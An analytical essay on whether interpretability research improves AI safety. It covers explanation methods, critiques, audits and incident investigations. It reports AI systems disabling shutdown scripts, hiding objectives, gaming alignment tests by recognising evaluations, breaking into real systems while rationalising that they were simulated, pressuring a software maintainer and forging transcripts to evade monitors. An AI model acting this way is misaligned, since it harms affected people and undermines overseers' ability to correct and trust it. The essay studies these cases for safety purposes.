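It did offer an argument from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few short rules. Explaining a pattern in the grid might require describing a large arrangement of cells, so an explanation can be much longer than the system it explains. Small moving shapes called gliders show why the search for an explanation might still succeed. Gliders can affect the grid's overall behaviour only if they often arise by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should also find them.

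The argument is weakest for the cases that matter most to safety. A glider in the Game of Life is easy to find because it appears often. A mechanism that activates only in 2032 might do almost nothing during training, in which case any search that selects explanations by how much ordinary behaviour they account for would miss it.

Cryptography presents a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond the program's outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless. Winer says ARC plans to get round this by watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it forms.

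In ARC's version of its principle for this plan, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training algorithm and takes about as long. ARC would consider doubling the cost of a model well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. But the method would be of little use to an outside auditor who received only the finished weights. Winer reports that ARC still has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find and use structure, and says that continued failure on simple cases would be a "huge red flag".

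### Facts about the world

Even a complete account of a model's weights can't explain everything the model does. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". An explanation can describe how the model stores and retrieves this fact, but the answer is right because the tower is in Paris, and the explanation has to take facts like that as given.

An explanation can take too much as given. "The model answers honestly when people test it" is also a regularity in the data, but an explanation that assumed it would leave out what the safety team needs to know, which is whether the model is honest or has learned to recognise a test.

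For Winer, whether sampling is acceptable depends on what training has optimised. Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how many users ask about homework and how many about relationships, so someone has to count. This is acceptable because nothing has shaped users' habits to look good to the people testing the model. Training has shaped the model's weights to look good to those people, and may have shaped the weights to deceive them. ARC would therefore use samples to learn about the world, but would rely only on the model's structure to learn about the model.

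This is a sensible rule, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Christiano accepts that researchers would need machine learning to describe the real world at all, so the description of the inputs would come from a learned model. After release, the inputs also depend on the model, because a user who believes its lie asks a different next question from a user who doubts it. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though it now sees a series of definite technical questions where it used to have no approach.

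Someone also has to decide what to estimate, because ARC's method needs a mathematical definition of the behaviour to look for. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the plan. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that the weights determine what a model computes, but not whether the result serves people's intentions. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another. A detector could supply the definition, but a model cleverer than the detector might learn to fool it.

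### An explanation that nobody can read

ARC doesn't expect anyone to read *π*. It could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible, because only the estimator uses it. Hilton concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for such a thing.

A commenter asked Christiano what this would mean for a chess program. Christiano replied that the explanation should let ARC predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing the games out. If the program stopped trying in certain positions, the estimated chance of winning would fall there, though the explanation would never produce the sentence "the program isn't trying". Similarly, a developer could estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. Christiano expects that probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless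 the attempt is so good that even an investigation would miss it.

Whether *π* explains anything depends on which account of explanation one accepts. Hempel asked for a derivation that shows the outcome was to be expected, and *π* helps to provide something close to that, though with an estimate instead of a strict deduction. It also avoids the flagpole problem, because the estimator works from weights and inputs to outputs, which is the direction of causation. It would also do well on Woodward's standard, because it would answer a huge range of questions about what the model would do in other circumstances. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to help people understand, and *π* clearly fails that test.

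Woodward's standard seems better for this purpose. A barometer reading predicts a storm without explaining it. An account that uses the model's actual causes to answer correctly what would have happened under different conditions has what the barometer reading lacks, even if it is too long for a person to follow. ARC's account doesn't automatically have this advantage, because only the requirement that *G* be mechanistic rules out barometers, and that requirement is undefined.

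A reader who can't follow an explanation can't spot its mistakes. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check that *π* is true, because it hopes for a guarantee that the explaining algorithm works on average over the randomness in training. Compact proofs are much safer in this respect, since their guarantees hold even if the explanation is wrong. Without the guarantee ARC hopes for, a team could compare the estimates with actual counts wherever failures are common enough to count. But to rely on the estimates for one-in-a-billion failures, the team would have to assume that the estimator works as well on rare events as on common ones. ARC forbids this kind of inference within the estimator itself.

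An unreadable explanation also helps only with the questions people think to ask. Suppose a team defines a lie as a false statement that contradicts what the model believes, and uses the estimator to predict how often its model will lie to customers. The model has learned to mislead them by leaving things out, like the one that reported nine passed tests and didn't mention the tenth. The estimator would correctly give a very low rate of lying, because omissions don't fit the team's definition. Someone who could read the mechanism might notice that it selects what to leave out.

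## Usefulness: whether a correct finding improves safety work

A finding can be faithful to the model, correctly labelled and well tested on new inputs, and still leave a safety team doing what it would have done anyway. Suppose the team with the lying feature already has a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. It collects 100 new lies and counts how many each combination of checks catches, with every combination set to raise the same number of false alarms (the numbers are invented):

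| Checks in use | Lies caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 80 |
| Monitor and lying feature | 94 |
| Monitor and plain probe | 96 |
| All three | 97 |

Adding the feature to the monitor catches 14 more lies. Adding a plain probe instead catches 16 more, and someone could train that probe on labelled transcripts in an afternoon. Once the probe is running, the feature catches only one more lie. The researchers may still be right about what the feature is, but the team would lose very little by ignoring it.

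### The complaint about the track record

Critics say most of the field's findings end up like this. In a 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that nearly all the proposed ways for interpretability to reduce the danger from AI either required too much of the tools or had an easier alternative. The same year, in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper asked what an engineer could do with the results. Casper thought researchers too often settled for explanations that looked convincing on small models, instead of planting a flaw in a network and checking whether their tools helped anyone find it.

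Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott thought little had changed two years later. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they blame the field's aim more than the effort put into it. They see a large network as a complex system whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few mechanisms a person could follow, and they would rather study and control broader patterns in its activations.

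A developer has to decide whether to release, restrict or retrain a model. Even a correct finding about the model's internals changes that decision only if it gives the developer a reason that behavioural tests and written reasoning don't already give. Researchers had published features, circuits and probes for years, but critics saw hardly any decisions that had depended on one.

Some critics go further and object to the goal of finding out whether a model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers would reject. They think partial progress towards this goal is impossible, because one either knows or doesn't. In their view, researchers therefore settle for substitutes, such as predicting the network's behaviour, which anyone can find out by running it.

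This goes too far. Running a model doesn't reveal failures too rare to sample, so ARC wants to estimate them from the model's structure. Evidence about scheming can also be stronger or weaker, as it can when a company investigates an employee for fraud. The complaint about the track record is harder to answer, and one of the field's best-known teams has accepted much of it.

### Choose a task, then try the easy method

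In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why they no longer aim to reverse engineer whole networks. They see progress in the field's recent work, but they think the useful results came from very incomplete understanding and that a nearly complete account of a model remains far out of reach.

Their alternative starts with a "North Star", a goal that would matter for safety, such as being able to tell whether a model is scheming. Nobody can measure progress towards that goal directly, so the researcher chooses a **proxy task**, a measurable task on which success counts as evidence of progress. The researcher then checks whether success on the task would really make the goal seem closer, and chooses a different task if it wouldn't.

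The team's main example of working without a specific task to test against is its own research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how well they reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. The designs improved by this measure, but nobody knew how useful a smaller error was unless it reached zero, which was never realistic. The researchers now think they would have learned much faster by testing whether SAEs helped with a specific task.

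A proxy can also mislead, because a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about when they optimise it hard enough. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxies and to replace any that no longer track the goal.

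Once there is a task, the advice is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, forcing the model to begin its answer with chosen words, steering, and plain probes. Elaborate tools are recommended only where these fail.

The team tried this on a model that seemed to resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script on the computer it was using, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown.

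The researchers started by reading Gemini's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even after this clarification, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model. For Gemini, though, the prompt change provided causal evidence that would be hard to match for many published circuits.

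In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers write that interpretability is good at producing unexpected qualitative insights but poor at being complete or precise. They therefore recommend using it for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", such as investigating whether a model deliberately sabotaged one piece of code. This fits Nanda's doubts about using interpretability to rule out deception.

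### Two objections to judging by results

A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that scientists rarely know in advance how important discoveries will be used. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and they would probably have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The commenter sees the pragmatic turn as part of a wider habit in AI safety of making small improvements because people no longer expect to solve the main problem.

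Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks they can succeed that way should usually prefer it. The DeepMind team accepts that the biggest insights may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of that work the field needs. But it argues that most people in the field already prefer to follow their curiosity, so one more researcher would probably do more good on a practical task.

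Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, since hardly anyone remembers the people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. The objection still stands, because a field may need many failures for each success. But it only supports funding some open-ended research, and doesn't give a developer a reason to rely on a particular feature when deciding whether to release a model next month.

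The other objection is that when work is scored by results, researchers stop trying to understand what they study. The commenter who brought up Newton thinks this has already happened in AI, where early researchers wanted to understand thinking, but the field turned to more easily measured scores with the rise of deep learning. The same could happen in interpretability. If a plain probe beats an SAE by two points, a team that cares only about the score will keep the probe without asking what it detects. But a probe can score highly without detecting the process behind a behaviour, as GLM's replay of Gemini's transcripts showed.

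The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can be a test of understanding. A researcher can use a hypothesis to predict the effect of an intervention, then test the prediction. This is a good reply, but it depends on researchers choosing such tasks when easier ones are available. The team also suggests a time limit. It aims for early signs of progress within about two weeks, and recommends extending an exploration at most once if it has found no proxy task.

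Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer restrictions. According to the DeepMind essay, the team takes an interesting question and tries things until they understand what is going on. They find objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before then, and they are wary of focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team considers them unusually successful at this approach and doesn't expect most of its readers to be able to copy them.

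### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. For most of its history it pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully, but on 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

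One of Lindsey's reasons is that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do, so there is more to investigate, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment.

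These reasons differ in kind from DeepMind's regret about 2024. Lindsey argues that the need for internal evidence has grown, which could be true even if the critics were right about the years before. But a growing need for a tool isn't evidence that it works. That evidence has to come from cases where somebody used the tool and compared it with something else.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

The DeepMind team had good reason to expect SAEs to make better detectors. A plain probe can put weight on every activation, so it easily learns spurious patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, each supposedly a recognisable concept, has fewer ways to fit those patterns and should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

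In March 2025 the team reported testing this idea on the detection of harmful requests. It trained plain probes on a model's activations and other probes on small sets of SAE features, then compared them on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. SAE probes using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones they did distinctly worse than the plain probes, which were nearly perfect. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

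The researchers also trained plain probes on the SAE's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. These probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts too. The SAE's approximation had apparently lost information that the task needed, so the restriction to a few features wasn't the only problem.

Looking back in December, the DeepMind team wrote that its prediction seemed mostly false, and that SAEs had done similarly badly at removing knowledge from a model. It mentions one result in favour of SAEs, which were better at detecting personal information such as names and addresses. Even then, the SAE did worse when the test used only English text.

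The winning method in these experiments was a plain probe, which is a direction in the activations. It worked without an account of how the model recognises a harmful request. A second language model could judge each prompt without access to the first model's internals, but a developer would have to pay for it to read every message. Google DeepMind points out that a probe is extremely cheap to run because it reuses computation the model has already done, and suggests using probes as a first layer, with more expensive checks behind them.

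SAEs did better when the researchers didn't know what to look for. The DeepMind team found features that track whether a model knows about a given person or thing. Their search made no reference to refusing questions, but steering with the features affected whether the model said it didn't know. The team couldn't have found these features with a labelled dataset, because someone has to think of a property before labelling examples of it. They concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know their target do better to build a dataset for it.

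The researchers already knew they were looking for lying when they found the lying feature. They had 100 transcripts with lies and 100 honest ones, which is enough to train a plain probe. The case for the SAE would be stronger if it had found a feature for a kind of dishonesty that nobody had put in the transcripts.

### Audits of models with something to hide

Casper wanted researchers to plant a flaw and see whether anyone could find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The model learned about supposed quirks of these graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and exploited them even when this made its answers worse. It also learned not to admit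 this.

Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams who didn't know its objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so their success is not clear evidence that internal access helped. The DeepMind team notes that a small fraction of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a fancy search by meaning. An SAE is good for that kind of search because an auditor can look for texts that activate an interesting feature without guessing the words in them. In that case, the SAE was useful mainly for finding documents. The auditors didn't have to explain how the model pursued its objective, and someone with the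 data and an ordinary search engine might have reached the same conclusion.

A developer has its own training data, so it could realistically run this kind of search if a few bad documents had caused the problem. But a hidden objective could also develop because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and then there might be no document describing it.

To separate the two advantages, one could run the same audit with internal tools, with the training data, with both and with neither. *AuditBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison between sets of tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that direct questions don't reveal, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent audits the models with different sets of tools to show what each tool adds.

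The agent did best with tools that needed no internal access, especially those that used another language model to write many varied prompts for the model under audit. Tools that used that model's internals could also help, but less. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers examined them separately but didn't improve the agent's results, perhaps because the agent used them badly or couldn't tell good evidence from noise. A tool that would help an expert can therefore fail in an automated audit.

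How often the agent found a hidden behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. Hidden behaviours that arise from ordinary training might be easier or harder to find than any of the planted ones. This comparison gives a developer no reason to start with internal tools, though it does not show that they are inferior in general.

The DeepMind team reports a similar result from experiments on extracting secrets from models, where the best method was to force the model to begin its reply with words like "My secret plan is" and let it continue. Another method is to have the model write the user's next message, which can contain information the model withholds when it replies as the assistant. Both methods require some control over the text of the conversation, but no access to activations.

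### A model that recognised its tests

The DeepMind team's favourite example of useful work is from Anthropic's 2025 pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind essay, this happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them, not because it had become perfectly behaved.

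Lindsey's team found a direction in Sonnet's activations that represented evaluation awareness, and subtracted it while the model took the tests. This only partly solved the problem of Sonnet recognising tests, but the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The original tests had been measuring whether Sonnet could recognise a test, and would have given Anthropic a badly mistaken picture of the model.

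Subtracting the direction may have raised misbehaviour from 0% to 8% because Sonnet had been hiding behaviour that it would show whenever it didn't suspect a test. But the direction might also carry something else, such as part of Sonnet's reluctance to do harm. Subtracting it would then create misbehaviour that Sonnet would never show otherwise. The DeepMind team raises a possibility of this kind and doesn't think it happened here. The team is less sure that the direction is labelled correctly, and wonders whether it tracks awareness of fictional scenarios in general.

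Experiments could help with both doubts. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size, as with the lying feature, would check for general damage to the model. If the increase appeared only on tests that Sonnet had recognised as tests, and not in equally tempting situations that it had taken to be real, that would be good evidence that awareness of being tested had been suppressing the behaviour.

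Lindsey's researchers didn't have to explain how Sonnet recognises a test. The DeepMind team classifies this as using a model's internals for control, as distinct from understanding the model. Still, the researchers needed a correct hypothesis about why the scores were so good, and the subtraction tested it. On Woodward's account, the hypothesis is a modest explanation because it identifies something that makes a difference to the outcome. SAEs didn't do better than ordinary steering here either, despite years of work that people had hoped would produce cleaner directions.

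Without internal access, researchers would instead have to write more convincing tests. This is hard when the model can recognise text written by another language model, because that rules out most of the easy ways to produce them. The DeepMind team says it can't think of any method it would expect to beat steering on this problem. The case for internal access is therefore much stronger here than in the audits, where an easier method usually did at least as well.

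The steering corrected a measurement on which Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4.5 depended. Anthropic still released the model, so a critic could question whether the correction changed any decision, but a developer with a less well-behaved model might have found 40% instead of 8%.

The researchers with the lying feature could use the same method to check whether signs of a test were keeping the feature off, which they couldn't tell from their transcripts because all of them came from tests. If they subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness and the lying feature then became active for most prompts, they would have good reason to distrust the 5% lying rate they measured after removing that feature. This could expose a serious gap in a well-understood explanation, even though they don't understand the evaluation-awareness direction very well.

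### What a model believed when it attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulated. A September assessment by Anthropic used several kinds of evidence about the same events, so we can compare what each contributed.

In the worst of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those machines to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that the internet was a simulation.

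Anthropic had at first taken this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. If the model sincerely believed that nothing was real, the main remedy would be better isolation. If it was looking for excuses to continue, its training needed to change as well. So the investigators tried to find out what was behind the model's statements, mostly by altering the transcript and letting the model continue:

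| What the investigators did | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed a separate copy of the model each piece of evidence in isolation | The model took it as a sign of a real system | 1% | 79% |
| Added realistic evidence just before the model committed to the upload | The model wrote that the target might be real | about 11% | 88% |
| The same change | The model acted outside its sandbox | about 45% | about 45% |
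| Reminded the model which systems were in scope, just before an action | The model stopped | 0% | 90% |

Mythos 5 could evidently recognise signs of the real internet when it saw them in isolation, but it could also say that the target might be real and carry on anyway. A single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. The scope reminder worked much less often if the model had taken a few more steps in the meantime, and with three turns in between it stopped the model only 40% of the time. The investigators suspect that the model continues with a plan because it is already carrying it out.

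They also paused the transcript and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. The effect is small, but it would be odd if the model simply believed it was in a simulation.

None of these tests used the model's activations. An outside auditor could run them with the transcript and a version of the model that lets people edit its earlier messages and reasoning.

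The internal evidence came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. If Mythos 5's activations represented unstated doubt that its surroundings were simulated, words like "probably" might show up in the activations but not in the text. The lens found such words slightly more often in sentences that called the environment simulated (11.6% of token positions) than in matched text (8.2%).

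The NLA descriptions provided a similar hint. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had an NLA description indicating that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text indicated this. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool produces such descriptions when a model is working in an actual simulation. NLA descriptions can also contain fabrications, as Anthropic acknowledges.

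The investigators then applied the NLA to 2,430 follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the descriptions may only summarise the text, because the model was in fact arguing that its environment was simulated and probably would have continued.

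An unreleased research model allowed a slightly better comparison. After it had broken into another company's systems, investigators asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that a target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said that it wouldn't, but in 210 of those it continued with the task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

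A control group is what the Mythos result lacked, but this one is convincing only if it was large. Suppose it consisted of just the 15 remaining answers. Even if those had the same underlying rate of about 5%, the chance of finding no signs among them would be

(200/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

so an empty result would be about as surprising as a coin landing heads.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence about Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its beliefs. This evidence agreed with the other tests, and the company would very likely have concluded without it that the model showed biased reasoning and recklessness. The investigators put the most trust in the chain of thought and the follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a little uncomfortable, since the chain of thought had misled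 the company in July.

In another of the incidents, investigators could explain most of the model's behaviour without examining the network's internals. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, and it knew that the company was real. When investigators replayed the moment, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading public pages or data. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. The model's behaviour depended far more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether it thought the target was real.

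The most practical lessons of the investigation also had little to do with activations. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further with more exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. This copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5's training and now considers that a mistake.

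It also tested one of the monitors it runs on transcripts. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When the investigators removed that reasoning and left just the actions and their results, the monitor did far better on this transcript, flagging about 50%.

The probe classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three main transcripts, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But they detect hacking of any kind, whatever the model believes or intends. They would also have blocked the legitimate part of the exercises, so Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity tests. As with Sonnet 4.5, a signal from the activations was useful to people who had no detailed explanation of it.

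Demand for such investigations is growing faster than the evidence about which methods they need. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs at the UK's AI Security Institute. In the most severe run, according to AISI's own investigation (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Lindsey cites Anthropic's work on this case and the earlier incidents as one reason for the interpretability team's new priorities.

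Investigators of the best-known AI incident of 2026 seem to have used no evidence from inside the models. In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found no mention of interpretability or activations in the reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into ways of editing the transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

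The best argument for having evidence other than a model's written record is a case where the model has tampered with that record. Yet OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Henry accepts that this supports monitoring written reasoning, but argues that the model's internals looked unreadable only because nobody read them. Afterwards, METR had no way to query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers didn't either. They therefore couldn't examine the model's activations, or use the follow-up questions and edited transcripts from which Anthropic learned the most.

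## Standards for relying on an explanation

Investigators who can examine a model's activations must still decide whether the resulting explanation is good enough to act on. The lying feature has a large causal effect, but its label is doubtful and it missed five lies, so careful researchers could disagree about whether to use it.

### What makes one explanation better than another

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, which they call explanatory virtues. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science:

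- **Bayesian.** A good explanation makes the observed data probable (accuracy), makes narrow predictions (precision), and was plausible given what people already knew (its prior).
- **Kuhnian.** Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, listed accuracy, internal consistency, wide scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it also succeeds on data that nobody had when they came up with it.
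- **Deutschian.** Karl Popper required explanations to be falsifiable. The physicist David Deutsch adds that they should be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust them to fit results that contradict them.
- **Nomological.** Hempel wanted explanations to appeal to general laws. It is a law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, but if every member of a school board is bald, that is a coincidence.

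The Bayesian tradition also provides a measure of how well an explanation connects separate observations. For an explanation *E*,

co-explanation = log₂ [ *P*(all the data | *E*) / product of *P*(each observation | *E*) ]

Suppose *E* implies that the lying feature has a 50% chance of being active on each of two wordings of a question, and that it will be active on both or neither. If the researchers find it active on both, that result had a probability of 0.5 under *E*. The probability would have been 0.25 if the two activations were independent, so the co-explanation is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. An explanation that treats the two activations as independent scores 0.

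An explanation's simplicity can be measured by the number of things it mentions, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differently. Training usually limits the number of active features, which corresponds to the first measure. But it takes about 16 bits to specify one feature out of 50,000 and 25 bits to specify one out of 34 million, so a larger SAE can need a longer description for the same number of active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimising description length instead gives a principled way to choose an SAE's size.

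They also grade four methods on a three-point scale, using their own judgement. Clustering, which sorts inputs into groups and represents each group by a typical member, gives testable predictions but no mechanism. SAEs do well on accuracy and get some credit for using the same features to describe all the activations at a layer. But their explanations can be easy to vary, because some features help reproduce the activations but hardly affect what the model does.

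Circuits are causal and testable, but researchers usually study them one at a time, and nobody has general laws that predict which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how any of them evolved. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity.

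When virtues conflict, counting them doesn't help. A complete list of a network's arithmetic steps is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, but it is far from simple and predicts nothing new. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary, and accept that researchers will balance the virtues differently for different purposes. On their definition, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

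log(accuracy) − complexity

The five lies that the lying feature missed show how this could mislead a safety team. If adding a second route to lying improves the fit to the data by 12 bits but takes 30 bits to describe, the formula favours the account with one route. That account may be a reasonable guess about the model, although training doesn't guarantee that a network's mechanisms are simple. But it would be a poor reason to release the model, because the second route is what the team most needs to know about.

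### Five things to measure

The virtues are hard to turn into a test that two laboratories would run the same way. In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose a more practical framework with five dimensions. They complain that researchers often report only favourable examples and leave out obvious baselines.

- **Attribution faithfulness:** how closely the importance that a method assigns to each component matches the effect of intervening on it.
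- **Completeness:** how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- **Stability:** whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrase.
- **Causal validity:** whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- **Human interpretability:** whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

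Each dimension comes with suggested formulas. Removing the lying feature cut lying from 40% to 5%, so its necessity score is 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If removing the feature also made truthful role-play 20 points worse and changed the rate of refusals by 15 points, its specificity would be

35 / (35 + 20 + 15) = 0.5

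The second score reflects a side effect that the first does not, but only if someone thought to test role-play. Without that test, specificity would rise to 35/50, or 0.7.

The score for paraphrases is 1 minus the ratio of the effect's variance to its mean square. If removing the feature lowers lying by 50 points with one wording and by 10 with another, the score is 1 − 400/1,300, or about 0.69. An effect that was the same for every wording would score 1.

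Barez and colleagues also recommend an order of work. Researchers first specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and what will count as success. They then choose baselines, such as random directions, single neurons and trained probes, and run their method several times with different seeds and settings. Finally, they measure all five dimensions and report both failures and successes. Following this order, the researchers with the lying feature would have had to train a plain probe too, and would have learned early on whether the SAE added anything.

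The survey admits that other formulas could be equally good and that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis. A full evaluation may also require too many resources for a large model, studies with people are slow and subjective, and a method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.

Barez and colleagues think strong methods should do well on all five dimensions, which seems too strict for some uses. An automatic alarm can be valuable even if nobody can read the explanation behind it. A finding could also do well on all five and still be unsafe to rely on if the model recognised every prompt in the evaluation as a test.

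### Findings that lead to decisions

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research by what people can do with it. It calls a finding actionable if it informs a decision that people wouldn't otherwise have made and that serves some purpose outside interpretability.

Orgad and colleagues rate work on how precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well that action has been tested (validation). The claim "This could help safety research" rates low on both. Stating the level at which the lying feature should trigger an alarm, and reporting how many lies this catches on new prompts, would rate high on both. They place the name circuit in GPT-2 small at the low end, though they value it as groundwork, and several methods for editing a model's knowledge at the high end.

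They also object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. They argue that a method should have to beat ordinary alternatives, and cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

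This is close to Google DeepMind's advice to test ideas on proxy tasks, but Orgad and colleagues also count benefits unrelated to safety, such as helping a radiologist decide when to trust a diagnosis. They don't want every project to have an immediate use.

Some researchers argue that a successful application is evidence that a finding reflects the model and isn't an artefact of the analysis. It is limited evidence, because an application can succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Many supporters of London's nineteenth-century sewers believed that foul air caused cholera, but the sewers reduced cholera by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. A team could likewise reduce a model's lying by removing a feature it had mislabelled, and would discover the mistake only when the same method failed on a different kind of lie.

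The most important use of interpretability in release decisions is verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms. Orgad and colleagues say that doing this credibly is largely an unsolved problem, even for models whose weights anyone can download.

### How much evidence is enough

The lack of set thresholds for accepting an explanation is an old problem. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't decide whether to accept a hypothesis without considering how bad a mistake would be. A company checking that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs to be much surer than one checking a batch of belt buckles. Neither company can work out from the data alone how sure to be. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis **inductive risk**.

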